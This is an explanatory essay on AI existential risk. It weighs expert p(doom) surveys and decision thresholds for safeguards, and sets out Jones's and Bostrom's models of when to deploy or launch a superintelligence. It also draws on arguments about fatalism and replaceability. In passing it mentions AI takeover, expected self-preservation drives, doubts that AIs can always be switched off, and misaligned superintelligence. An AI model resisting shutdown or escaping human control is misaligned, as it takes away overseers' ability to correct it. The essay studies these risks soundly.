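# Does a disagreement about existential risk from AI matter if both sides expect unsafe deployment anyway?

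## What do the two sides agree on, and what is left to dispute?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of that future's value. People who work on AI disagree sharply about the size of this risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.

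Whether companies will deploy such systems before anyone has good reason to trust them is a separate question. A deployment is unsafe when someone puts an AI system to use, inside a company or publicly, without good grounds for confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe. This depends on the evidence available at the time, not on the outcome. An owner who runs a lift without inspecting it runs it unsafely even if it never falls. So a person can expect unsafe deployment and still expect humanity to survive it.

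Take two forecasters, A and B. Both put unsafe deployment at 90%. Given that it happens, A puts existential catastrophe at 60% and B at 5%. Each of these numbers is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. The 60% and the 5% are conditional risks: probabilities of existential catastrophe given that unsafe deployment happens. The number people usually trade in public is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at all, and definitions and time limits vary a good deal from speaker to speaker. The two kinds of number fit together like this, with "deployment" short for unsafe deployment:

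P(catastrophe) = P(deployment) × P(catastrophe given deployment) + P(no deployment) × P(catastrophe given no deployment)

Suppose for simplicity that AI causes no existential catastrophe unless someone deploys it unsafely. The second product is then zero. A's total is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and B's is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The totals differ by a factor of twelve, as their conditional risks do, because both are multiplied by the same 90%. The simplification has little effect on the totals. If both thought there was a 5% risk even without unsafe deployment (a government might use a well-tested system to make its rule permanent, say), each total would rise by half a percentage point.

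Two people can also report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about both probabilities behind it. Someone who puts unsafe deployment at 20%, and the risk of existential catastrophe given unsafe deployment at 50%, arrives at a p(doom) of 10%. So does someone who is certain of unsafe deployment and puts the conditional risk at 10%.

With the deployment forecast agreed, A and B may still disagree about:

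- the conditional risk itself;
- how far anyone can change the conditional risk, for example through safety research or better monitoring of systems already in use;
- how far anyone can change the chance of deployment;
- how bad the outcome would be, since one of them may think a future in which humans live on under the control of machines nearly as bad as extinction and the other may not;
- what the words mean, since a dispute over "doom" can turn out to be partly a dispute about the word.

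The size of the risk doesn't determine how easily it can be reduced. A might think the risk is high and nearly impossible to reduce, while B thinks it is low and easy to reduce further. There is some evidence on what experts think mitigation could achieve, though it concerns disasters smaller than existential ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 participants judged the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years, with "catastrophic" meaning something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With no change of course, they put that chance at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. They expected pragmatic mitigations to make AI's harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% in several areas, including dangerous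 capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% in all 24.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilization from extinction. A catastrophe could kill billions and leave survivors, so an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that would kill them too. The paper also notes that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without its time span and assumptions. Hubinger's figure covers a decade. A and B have set no time limit, so if A is thinking of this century and B of the next ten years, some of the gap between 60% and 5% comes only from the different time spans.

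### Two readings of "it will happen anyway"

Both forecasters might sum up their shared 90% by saying that unsafe deployment will happen anyway. That could mean that it is likely, all things considered, including what people will probably do about it, or that nothing anyone does will make a difference. The 90% alone isn't enough to tell which is right. A committee member can put the chance that a motion passes at 90% and still have a vote on it, and her forecast may be that high partly because she expects the opponents to stay at home.

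In public discussion, people shift from one reading to the other. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. That is a claim about difficulty, and governments did sign those treaties. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast is compatible with A's and B's 90%, because one government can hold back one system while other companies release theirs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can affect deployment.

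If unsafe deployment is coming whatever anyone does, as the stronger reading says, the rest of the argument may well seem pointless. The 60% and 5% are then the odds of an event that neither forecaster controls, and arguing about them won't change what happens. The weaker reading allows a similar complaint. B's 4.5% chance of losing everything is already far more than anyone would accept from a power station, so both A and B have ample reason to oppose unsafe deployment and support work on safety. On this view they have an idle disagreement, meaning a real disagreement about facts whose resolution would not change any available choice.

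The reply is that people decide not only whether to deploy, but also how much to spend on lowering the conditional risk and what to give up for a delay. A measure that halved the conditional risk would lower the total risk by 27 percentage points on A's numbers and by 2.25 on B's. If the measure requires little sacrifice, both should want it. If it means forgoing years of medical progress, A may reasonably accept that loss and B refuse it. The disagreement is then decision-relevant, because settling it could change which available option someone should choose, or how much they should spend on it. This argument doesn't require that anyone can stop deployment, only that something about how deployment goes is still undecided.

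### How far apart the experts are

A and B are invented. The distance between them is not, although the surveys that measure it ask rather different things.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites p(doom) estimates ranging from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). To find out why estimates differ so much, Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale but were not asked for a p(doom), so there is no median to report. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Evidently someone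 can be concerned about the risk and still give it a fairly low estimate, which is roughly B's position.

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People in the "tool" cluster tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Across the whole sample, 35% agreed with the statement about turning AIs off, while 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems. Whether an off switch always works affects the conditional risk, because a company that has one can recover from deploying a system recklessly. Safety researchers agreed less than industry professionals that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5 compared with 3.57. But the sample included about ten safety researchers at most, mostly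 from a single fellowship, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

The largest recent source of actual probabilities is the survey series run by AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The fourth round went out in December 2024 and its results appeared in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three variants of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51%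 of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Nearly half were therefore below 10%, in B's part of the range.

The previous round, in 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the same question, with 1,321 answers, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records. A doubling of the median sounds dramatic, but the mean hardly moved, and people answer such questions in round numbers, so going from 5% to 10% may amount to a single step on the scale they actually use. The spread is more telling. With half of the 2023 answers at 5% or below, a mean of 16.2% requires the other half to average more than 27%. (The paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models. The models' agreement with the human median in the newer survey is weak corroboration, since they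 learned from human writing.)

Small changes in the question's wording do not explain much of the spread. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the question, including one with a hundred-year limit, and in 2023 all three versions had medians of 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*. Retelling distorts the result more. On TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that warns against building superintelligence, gave the researchers' median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". That version leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition that is not in the main question.

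Smaller and newer surveys find the same wide range of estimates. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the same sample expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80%, others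 considered it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give an estimate. A's 60% is on the high side among experts, but some of them share it.

None of these samples is representative of everyone whose opinion might count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and that alternative framings can produce substantially different results. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts suspects its own sample has too few people from the leading AI companies. It is hard to say whether these biases raise or lower the median, but they don't explain the spread well, because it appears within every sample.

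A and B are also hard to place on these charts because they disagree about the conditional risk, while most of the surveys measure the total. Two respondents who answer 2% and 40% might differ over what an unsafe system would do, or only over whether anyone will deploy one. A few questions come closer to measuring the conditional risk. The Harvard event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the AI Impacts question with an added parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper lists the parenthesis among the likely reasons for the high figure, along with the self-selected audience and the two years or more between the surveys, but we can't tell how much each contributed.

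The Forecasting Research Institute separated its conditions more cleanly. It asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, a lower bar than existential catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These conditions specify how capable AI systems become but not how carefully anyone deploys them, so the forecasts still don't answer A's and B's question. The written reasons are closer to it. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach the 10% mark, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before then. Part of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is therefore comes from different expectations about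 how people will respond to the first warnings.

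## When does a difference in probability change a decision?

A and B would both support a safeguard with small drawbacks, but they may disagree as the drawbacks grow. Simple algebra is enough to find the point where their decisions start to differ.

Suppose that a government can buy a safeguard, such as compulsory monitoring of AI systems already in use, which cuts the conditional risk q by a fraction r. If r is 0.1, A expects the risk to fall from 60% to 54%, and B expects it to fall from 5% to 4.5%. Let d be the probability of unsafe deployment, and let c be the cost of the safeguard as a share of the loss from an existential catastrophe. A cost of 2% means that the government considers paying for the safeguard one-fiftieth as bad as the catastrophe. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is d × q. With it, the expected loss is d × q × (1 − r) plus the cost c, which the government pays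 whether or not anything goes wrong. So the safeguard is worth its cost if

d × q × r > c, which is the same as q > c / (d × r)

The right-hand side is a threshold, the probability at which the better of two options changes. With d at 0.9 and r at 0.1, it moves with the price as follows:

| Cost of the safeguard | Threshold for q | A (60%) | B (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the loss | 1.1% | buys | buys |
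| 2% of the loss | 22% | buys | declines |
| 10% of the loss | 111% | declines | declines |

The 111% figure is correct. Even someone certain that unsafe deployment would end in catastrophe would expect the safeguard to prevent only 9% of the loss, less than the 10% given up to use it.

The formula also bears on the thought that A and B have little left to argue about because they both expect unsafe deployment. If both put deployment at 30% instead of 90%, the threshold at the middle price would rise from 22% to 67%. Both would then decline, and their disagreement would be idle. So when a safeguard works after deployment, a shared expectation that deployment is coming can make the remaining disagreement matter more. (This assumes that the safeguard removes the same fraction of the risk whoever is right. Some measures work better when the danger is small to begin with.)

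### What it is worth to find out who is right

An official who gave A and B equal weight would put the conditional risk at 32.5%. That is above the threshold, so she would buy the safeguard at the 2% price. Her expected gain would be 0.09 × 32.5% minus the 2% cost, or 0.925% of the loss.

If she can learn which forecaster is right before she chooses, she buys the safeguard only if it is A, for a gain of 3.4% of the loss, and otherwise gains nothing. Her average gain is then 1.7% of the loss, compared with 0.925% if she buys without knowing. The difference, 0.775% of the loss, is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing rather than after. All of it comes from the one-half chance that B is right, when knowing this stops her from buying a safeguard that costs 1.55% of the loss more than it saves.

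She buys at the 0.1% price and declines at the 10% price, whichever side is right, so settling the dispute is worth nothing to her at either price. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who chooses by expected value, free information never lowers the expected value of a choice and raises it only if some possible answer would change the choice.

Settling the dispute is worth most to the official when she is closest to undecided. When the cost is about 2.9% of the loss, her 32.5% probability is exactly at the threshold, and the value of information peaks at 1.24% of the loss. When the cost is between 2.9% and 5.4%, she declines by default, and the information helps her if A is right. Above 5.4%, the information is worth nothing because even A would decline.

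Evidence usually favours one side without settling the question. At the 2% price, a study that picks the right forecaster 80% of the time would be worth 0.28% of the loss to the official, a bit over a third of the value of certainty. A study that is right only two times in three would be worth nothing to her, even though it could change her estimate a good deal. If it favoured B, her estimate would fall from 32.5% to 23.3%, but that is still above 22%, so she would still buy.

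### Idle for whom, and with which options?

Whether the difference between 60% and 5% matters depends on who is deciding and what options they have. If a cheaper form of monitoring lowers the price from 10% of the loss to 2%, A and B will disagree about whether to use it. If the price then falls to 0.1%, they will agree again. The same difference in probability may matter to a minister who sets the rules for deployment but not to a voter whose two candidates promise the same rules.

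People who work on AI risk have complained that they rarely see thresholds spelled out. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster wanted a statement like "below 2%, race; above 10%, don't" (the numbers are the poster's own inventions) but had found none. The poster mentions that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an influential report on AI risk, raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but could not tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations. By the formula, the increase would change a choice whose threshold lay between those figures, such as 7%, but not the choices with thresholds of 1.1% and 22%. The poster also cites another forum writer's argument that where exactly p(doom) falls between 1% and 99% hardly affects priorities. That may be true, but it implies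 that few important options have thresholds in that range, and someone would have to list the options to support it.

Choices about amounts are more sensitive than yes-or-no choices. Suppose the government can halve the conditional risk as many times as it likes, for 1% of the loss each time, and can buy part of a halving too. It should spend until the last bit of money reduces the expected loss by exactly what it costs. If h is the price of a halving, the best budget is

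h × log₂(d × q × ln 2 / h)

This comes to 5.2% of the loss for A and 1.6% for B. Both would stop at the same remaining total risk, about 1.4%, but A starts from a higher risk. Any difference in their probabilities now changes the budget, as long as the budget is above zero. If B persuaded A to lower the estimate from 60% to 50%, A's budget would shrink by about a quarter of a percentage point, but A would still give the same answer to the yes-or-no question at the 2% price.

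When the choice is how much to spend, a small disagreement about the risk nearly always changes the best budget but hardly ever matters much. If the true conditional risk is 60% and the government spends as if it were 50%, it ends up worse off by only about 0.03% of the loss. A disagreement as large as A's and B's matters a lot, and it matters more if the government wrongly sides with B, the optimist. Spending B's budget when A is right leaves the government worse off by 12% of the loss, compared with 2.3% for spending A's budget when B is right.

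### Growth against extinction

The safeguard example uses one number, c, for everything people give up. For AI, much of what they might give up is the benefit of the technology, and economists have tried to weigh that benefit directly against the risk.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. In his first model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by a rate g and carries a risk δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Another year is worth the danger as long as g exceeds δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption. Society should therefore stop when

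v = g / δ

Jones estimates v for the United States today at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is around $40,000. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises and at some point the AI should be switched off.

How quickly v rises depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At a γ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. With an annual risk of 1%, society stops when v reaches 10:

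- If γ is 1, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
- If γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the accepted risk is 4%.
- If γ is 3, it takes 2.4 years, with a 27% rise in consumption and a risk of 2%.

With an annual risk of 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not switch the AI on at all, whatever γ is. The threshold for starting is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. At a γ of 1, a forecaster who puts the annual risk at 1% would run the AI for forty years, while one who puts it at 2% would never start it. Two forecasters who put the risk at 3% and 30% would agree not to start it. Jones says that he made up the 1% and the 2%.

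His second model is closer to A and B. Here the risk comes all at once: on the day society adopts the AI, everyone dies with probability δ. Society should adopt it only if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI, provided that people survive the adoption. Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, with later years counting for less. He assumes that without AI consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite at once, the extreme case known as a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest one-off risks of extinction that his model accepts:

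| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the deaths | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Singularity | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Singularity, half the deaths | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If every catastrophe that A and B have in mind would kill everyone, B would adopt the AI and A would refuse in seven of the twelve cases, because B's 5% is below the limit and A's 60% is above it. Both would adopt the AI in two cases and refuse in the other three, although in one of those three B's 5% is above the limit by only a tenth of a percentage point.

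Infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% because the model caps wellbeing. When γ is 2 and v is 6, Americans today already have six-sevenths of the highest possible wellbeing, so infinite consumption can add only the last seventh. Once the model discounts later years, ordinary growth would supply half of that gain anyway, which leaves one-fourteenth, or 7.1%. The cap doesn't limit the benefit of a lower death rate, because longer lives and a lower chance of extinction are both gains in years of life. This is why halving the death rate has such a large effect when γ is 2 or 3.

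The limits also depend on how much the planner cares about people in the far future. Jones lowers the discount rate (net of births) from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later generations much more weight. For a singularity with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate alone, because extinction destroys a future that counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. B therefore switches from adopting to refusing in the first case, and A switches from refusing to adopting in the second, although neither has revised a probability.

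It would be unwise to rely on the 91.2%, because the model keeps the death rate without AI at 1% forever, so a society that refuses the AI never gets longer lives by any other route. That is hard to believe over a few centuries of medical research, and the patient planner's calculation depends on those centuries. The first model also makes refusing look worse than it is, because it keeps a society that never uses AI at today's consumption forever. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the analysis to include growth without AI and the progress that safety research could make during a pause. After finding an error in his code in 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is optimal for some settings where his original table had not shown it to be.

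Jones lists several of these omissions himself. His planner can't invest in making AI safer or wait for the risk to fall. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person faces a 10% chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they would want lower limits than the ones in the table.

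### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the investment in safety that his earlier paper left out. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he notes, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, his formal model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

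The same valuation can be used to estimate the most that A and B would each pay to reduce the risk. Assume again that the catastrophe kills everyone, and that it would come within twenty years. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk lowers B's total from 4.5% to 4.05%. At $10 million a life, that is worth $45,000 per person, or $2,250 a year over the twenty years. For A, the same programme is worth $27,000 per person a year. American GDP is roughly $85,000 a head, so both would support the programme if it cost 1% of GDP, and they would disagree if it cost between about 3% and 32%. If governments currently spend far less than 1%, A and B agree about the next step and disagree about how much further to go.

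A's figure probably overstates what a society would give up to avoid a large risk, because it is multiplied up from what people would pay to avoid small ones. Nobody can pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless they have it. Correcting for this would narrow the gap between A and B but not close it.

The figure also depends on other assumptions. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's secondhand account of Jones's results, gives 8.3% of GDP a year if the ten-year risk is half the original assumption and 5.9% if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk rather than half. Counting the lives of children and grandchildren raises the figure to 29.5%. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones is cautious about exact numbers.

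A difference in probability can also stop affecting the decision when future generations are counted. In the threshold formula, c is the safeguard's cost as a share of the loss from catastrophe. If counting future generations makes that loss a hundred times larger, a safeguard that cost 10% of the loss now costs 0.1%, and both A and B buy it. With enough future people counted, almost any safeguard is worth buying at almost any probability. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist case for preventing catastrophes, which rests on the value of the far future. In their view, it would have humanity reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They favour standard cost-benefit analysis, which they think already implies that governments should spend much more than they do.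 For a government that follows their advice, whether A or B is right will still matter after it has bought the safeguards that are worthwhile at either probability.

### When to launch a superintelligence

The most permissive thresholds come from Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has warned about existential risk for decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be best for the people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, in which only existing people count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway.

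In the simplest version, humanity launches now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The limit has the same form as Jones's δ*, which is one minus the ratio of the value of refusing to the value of success. It falls quickly as the value of success falls. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%, and A would refuse while B would launch, whereas both would launch if the limit were 97%.

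Bostrom's risk figures cover only human extinction, so a future in which people live long lives under machine control counts as a success. He suggests that, on these assumptions, the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not share human aims, could be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. A's and B's figures also include a permanent loss of control, so anyone using them in his model must first remove that part.

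"Now or never" is also an unusual pair of options, and most of the paper is about waiting. Let p be the current risk of extinction from a launch. Safety research shrinks it at a rate s, while people go on dying at a rate m₀ of one in 40 a year. After a successful launch they die at a rate m₁ of one in 1,400. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if the reduction in risk outweighs the lives lost during the delay. Working this through gives a simple rule: launch at once if

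p ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

and otherwise wait until the risk has fallen to that level. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, the level is 18.6%. B would launch immediately and A would wait 11 years. Bostrom also runs the model with a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about later years of life. Putting A's and B's conditional risks into his equations gives these waiting times:

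| Risk removed per year | A | B | A, 3% discounting | B, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | never launch | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 47 years | launch now |
| 10% | 11 years | launch now | 13 years | launch now |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 6.8 months | 4.2 years | 7.5 months |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 8.2 months | 1.8 years | 8.2 months |

Without discounting, A and B agree when safety research is nearly useless, since waiting gains little and people die in the meantime. They disagree most when research makes moderate progress, and less when progress is fast. Discounting has its largest effect in the top two rows. It removes most of the value of the centuries of extra life, so A finds the gamble too dangerous. Two people who both accept A's 60% could disagree by 47 years if only one of them discounts.

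Risk aversion makes much less difference here than it did for Jones. Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year, 3% discounting, and life twice as good after the launch as before, this γ lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. In the now-or-never choice, it would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%, and γ would have to reach roughly 0.74 before A refused to launch. The two γs measure different things, since Jones's applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life. The possible gain in lifespan is also large enough to justify launching even for someone who is quite risk-averse. But people's answers about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how they would value their thousandth year.

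The best launch date also depends on age. Suppose two people accept A's 60% and expect safety research to remove 10% of the risk a year. By the rule above, without discounting, someone with a life expectancy of ten years should want to wait two years, and someone with a life expectancy of sixty years should want to wait fourteen and a half. Bostrom concludes that, in general, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date is earlier still. But Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and possible future people also count.

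Many objections concern that exclusion of the future. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. The objection has force against the simplest model, which accepts any gamble with better than a one-in-35 chance of success. Another reader pointed out that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end, and predicted that others would quote the paper as a loose argument for speeding up. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote him that way. He replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. A third reader defended the approach,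 arguing that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and others who already exist.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *full speed ahead* he reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's practical advice is less one-sided than that. He recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause. In one scenario it removes risk at 70% a year for the first few months and 25% for the following year, then slows sharply. The best pause in that scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive development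 into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumes with a dangerous jump. He says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, because nobody controls the launch date in the way they assume.

In his final model, he returns to the value of information. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A dangerous system therefore tends to fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.58%, compared with choosing a fixed pause in advance. Sometimes it does so by delaying the launch, but in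 one scenario it brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk, because the decision-maker no longer has to hold back systems that keep passing.

One such test would help the official from earlier only a little. If the system passed, her estimate of the conditional risk would drop from 32.5% to 21.3%, just under her threshold of 22%, and she would decline the safeguard. If it failed, she would buy the safeguard. Because a pass would leave her nearly indifferent, the test is worth only 0.06% of the loss, compared with 0.775% for settling the dispute. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that would launch despite repeated failures gains nothing from even accurate tests.

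## If unsafe deployment is expected anyway, can anyone's choice still affect it?

Thresholds and launch dates help only someone who can buy a safeguard or hold back a launch. A person who thinks unsafe deployment will happen whatever anyone does may reply that nobody can do either. Philosophers have been answering such arguments for more than two thousand years.

### The lazy argument

In *On Fate* (44 BC), the Roman statesman Cicero sets out what the Greeks called the lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero notes that the argument works just as well if fate is replaced with the premise that it has always been true that you will recover.

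He also reports the reply of Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. Chrysippus thought that fate fixes everything, but that many outcomes are fated together with the acts that lead to them. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to add "whether or not he has an opponent", because wrestling takes two. A patient may likewise be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Anyone who says the patient will recover "whether or not" he calls one is assuming that the doctor makes no difference, which doesn't follow from the patient being fated to recover.

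Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) discusses a wartime version of this argument. During an air raid, the argument goes, either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, precautions are useless, and if it won't, they are unnecessary. But if you will survive, it is only trivially true that either you take precautions or you survive. It doesn't follow that you would survive without precautions, which is what you need to know when deciding whether to go to the shelter.

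A forecast supports the lazy conclusion no better than fate does. Suppose someone gives the United States and China a 5% chance of signing an effective treaty on AI. With the treaty she puts unsafe deployment at 15%, and without it at 94%. Her overall forecast is then

5% × 15% + 95% × 94% ≈ 90%

This is the 90% that A and B share, and it comes from someone who thinks a treaty would prevent most of the danger. Someone who thinks a treaty would make no difference could also reach 90%. An act matters if the forecast when people do it differs from the forecast when they don't, but the 90% is an average of the two.

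People who talk about p(doom) often conflate these numbers. Some critics of the term find it fatalistic because it invites people to bet on the future as if they were all spectators, when some of them can influence it. A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. If each government takes the other's 90% forecast as evidence that it doesn't intend to sign a treaty, the chance of a treaty falls from 5% towards zero and the forecast rises to 94%. A low number can mislead too. Someone might put catastrophe at 3% only because he expects governments to stop reckless launches, but a minister who hears "3%" may conclude that governments don't need to intervene.

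People usually defend giving a p(doom) by pointing out that a person can assign a probability to something that depends partly on her own conduct. For nearly everyone, that dependence is tiny. If the best and worst things she could do with her life would move p(doom) by a hundredth of a percentage point, her forecast is the same to any sensible number of digits. But the difference still matters for her decisions, because cutting the risk that eight billion people die by a hundredth of a percentage point avoids 800,000 deaths in expectation. A company or government may also be far more likely to affect the outcome than any one person. When people say that international action would greatly reduce the risk, they are describing what a group could do, which is consistent with each individual having little influence.

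### "If I don't, someone else will"

A company can accept all this and still think that its own restraint is pointless. It can agree that the outcome depends on what people do, but argue that its own choice makes no difference because a competitor would soon launch a similar system if it held back. This replaceability argument is much better than the lazy argument because it rests on a claim about cause and effect that may be true.

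Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else would take the job if he refused. Glover, who judges acts largely by their consequences, thinks this excuse sometimes holds, though less often than the people who use it suppose. The scientist has to count the side effects of his choice, including its effect on other scientists who are wondering whether to refuse.

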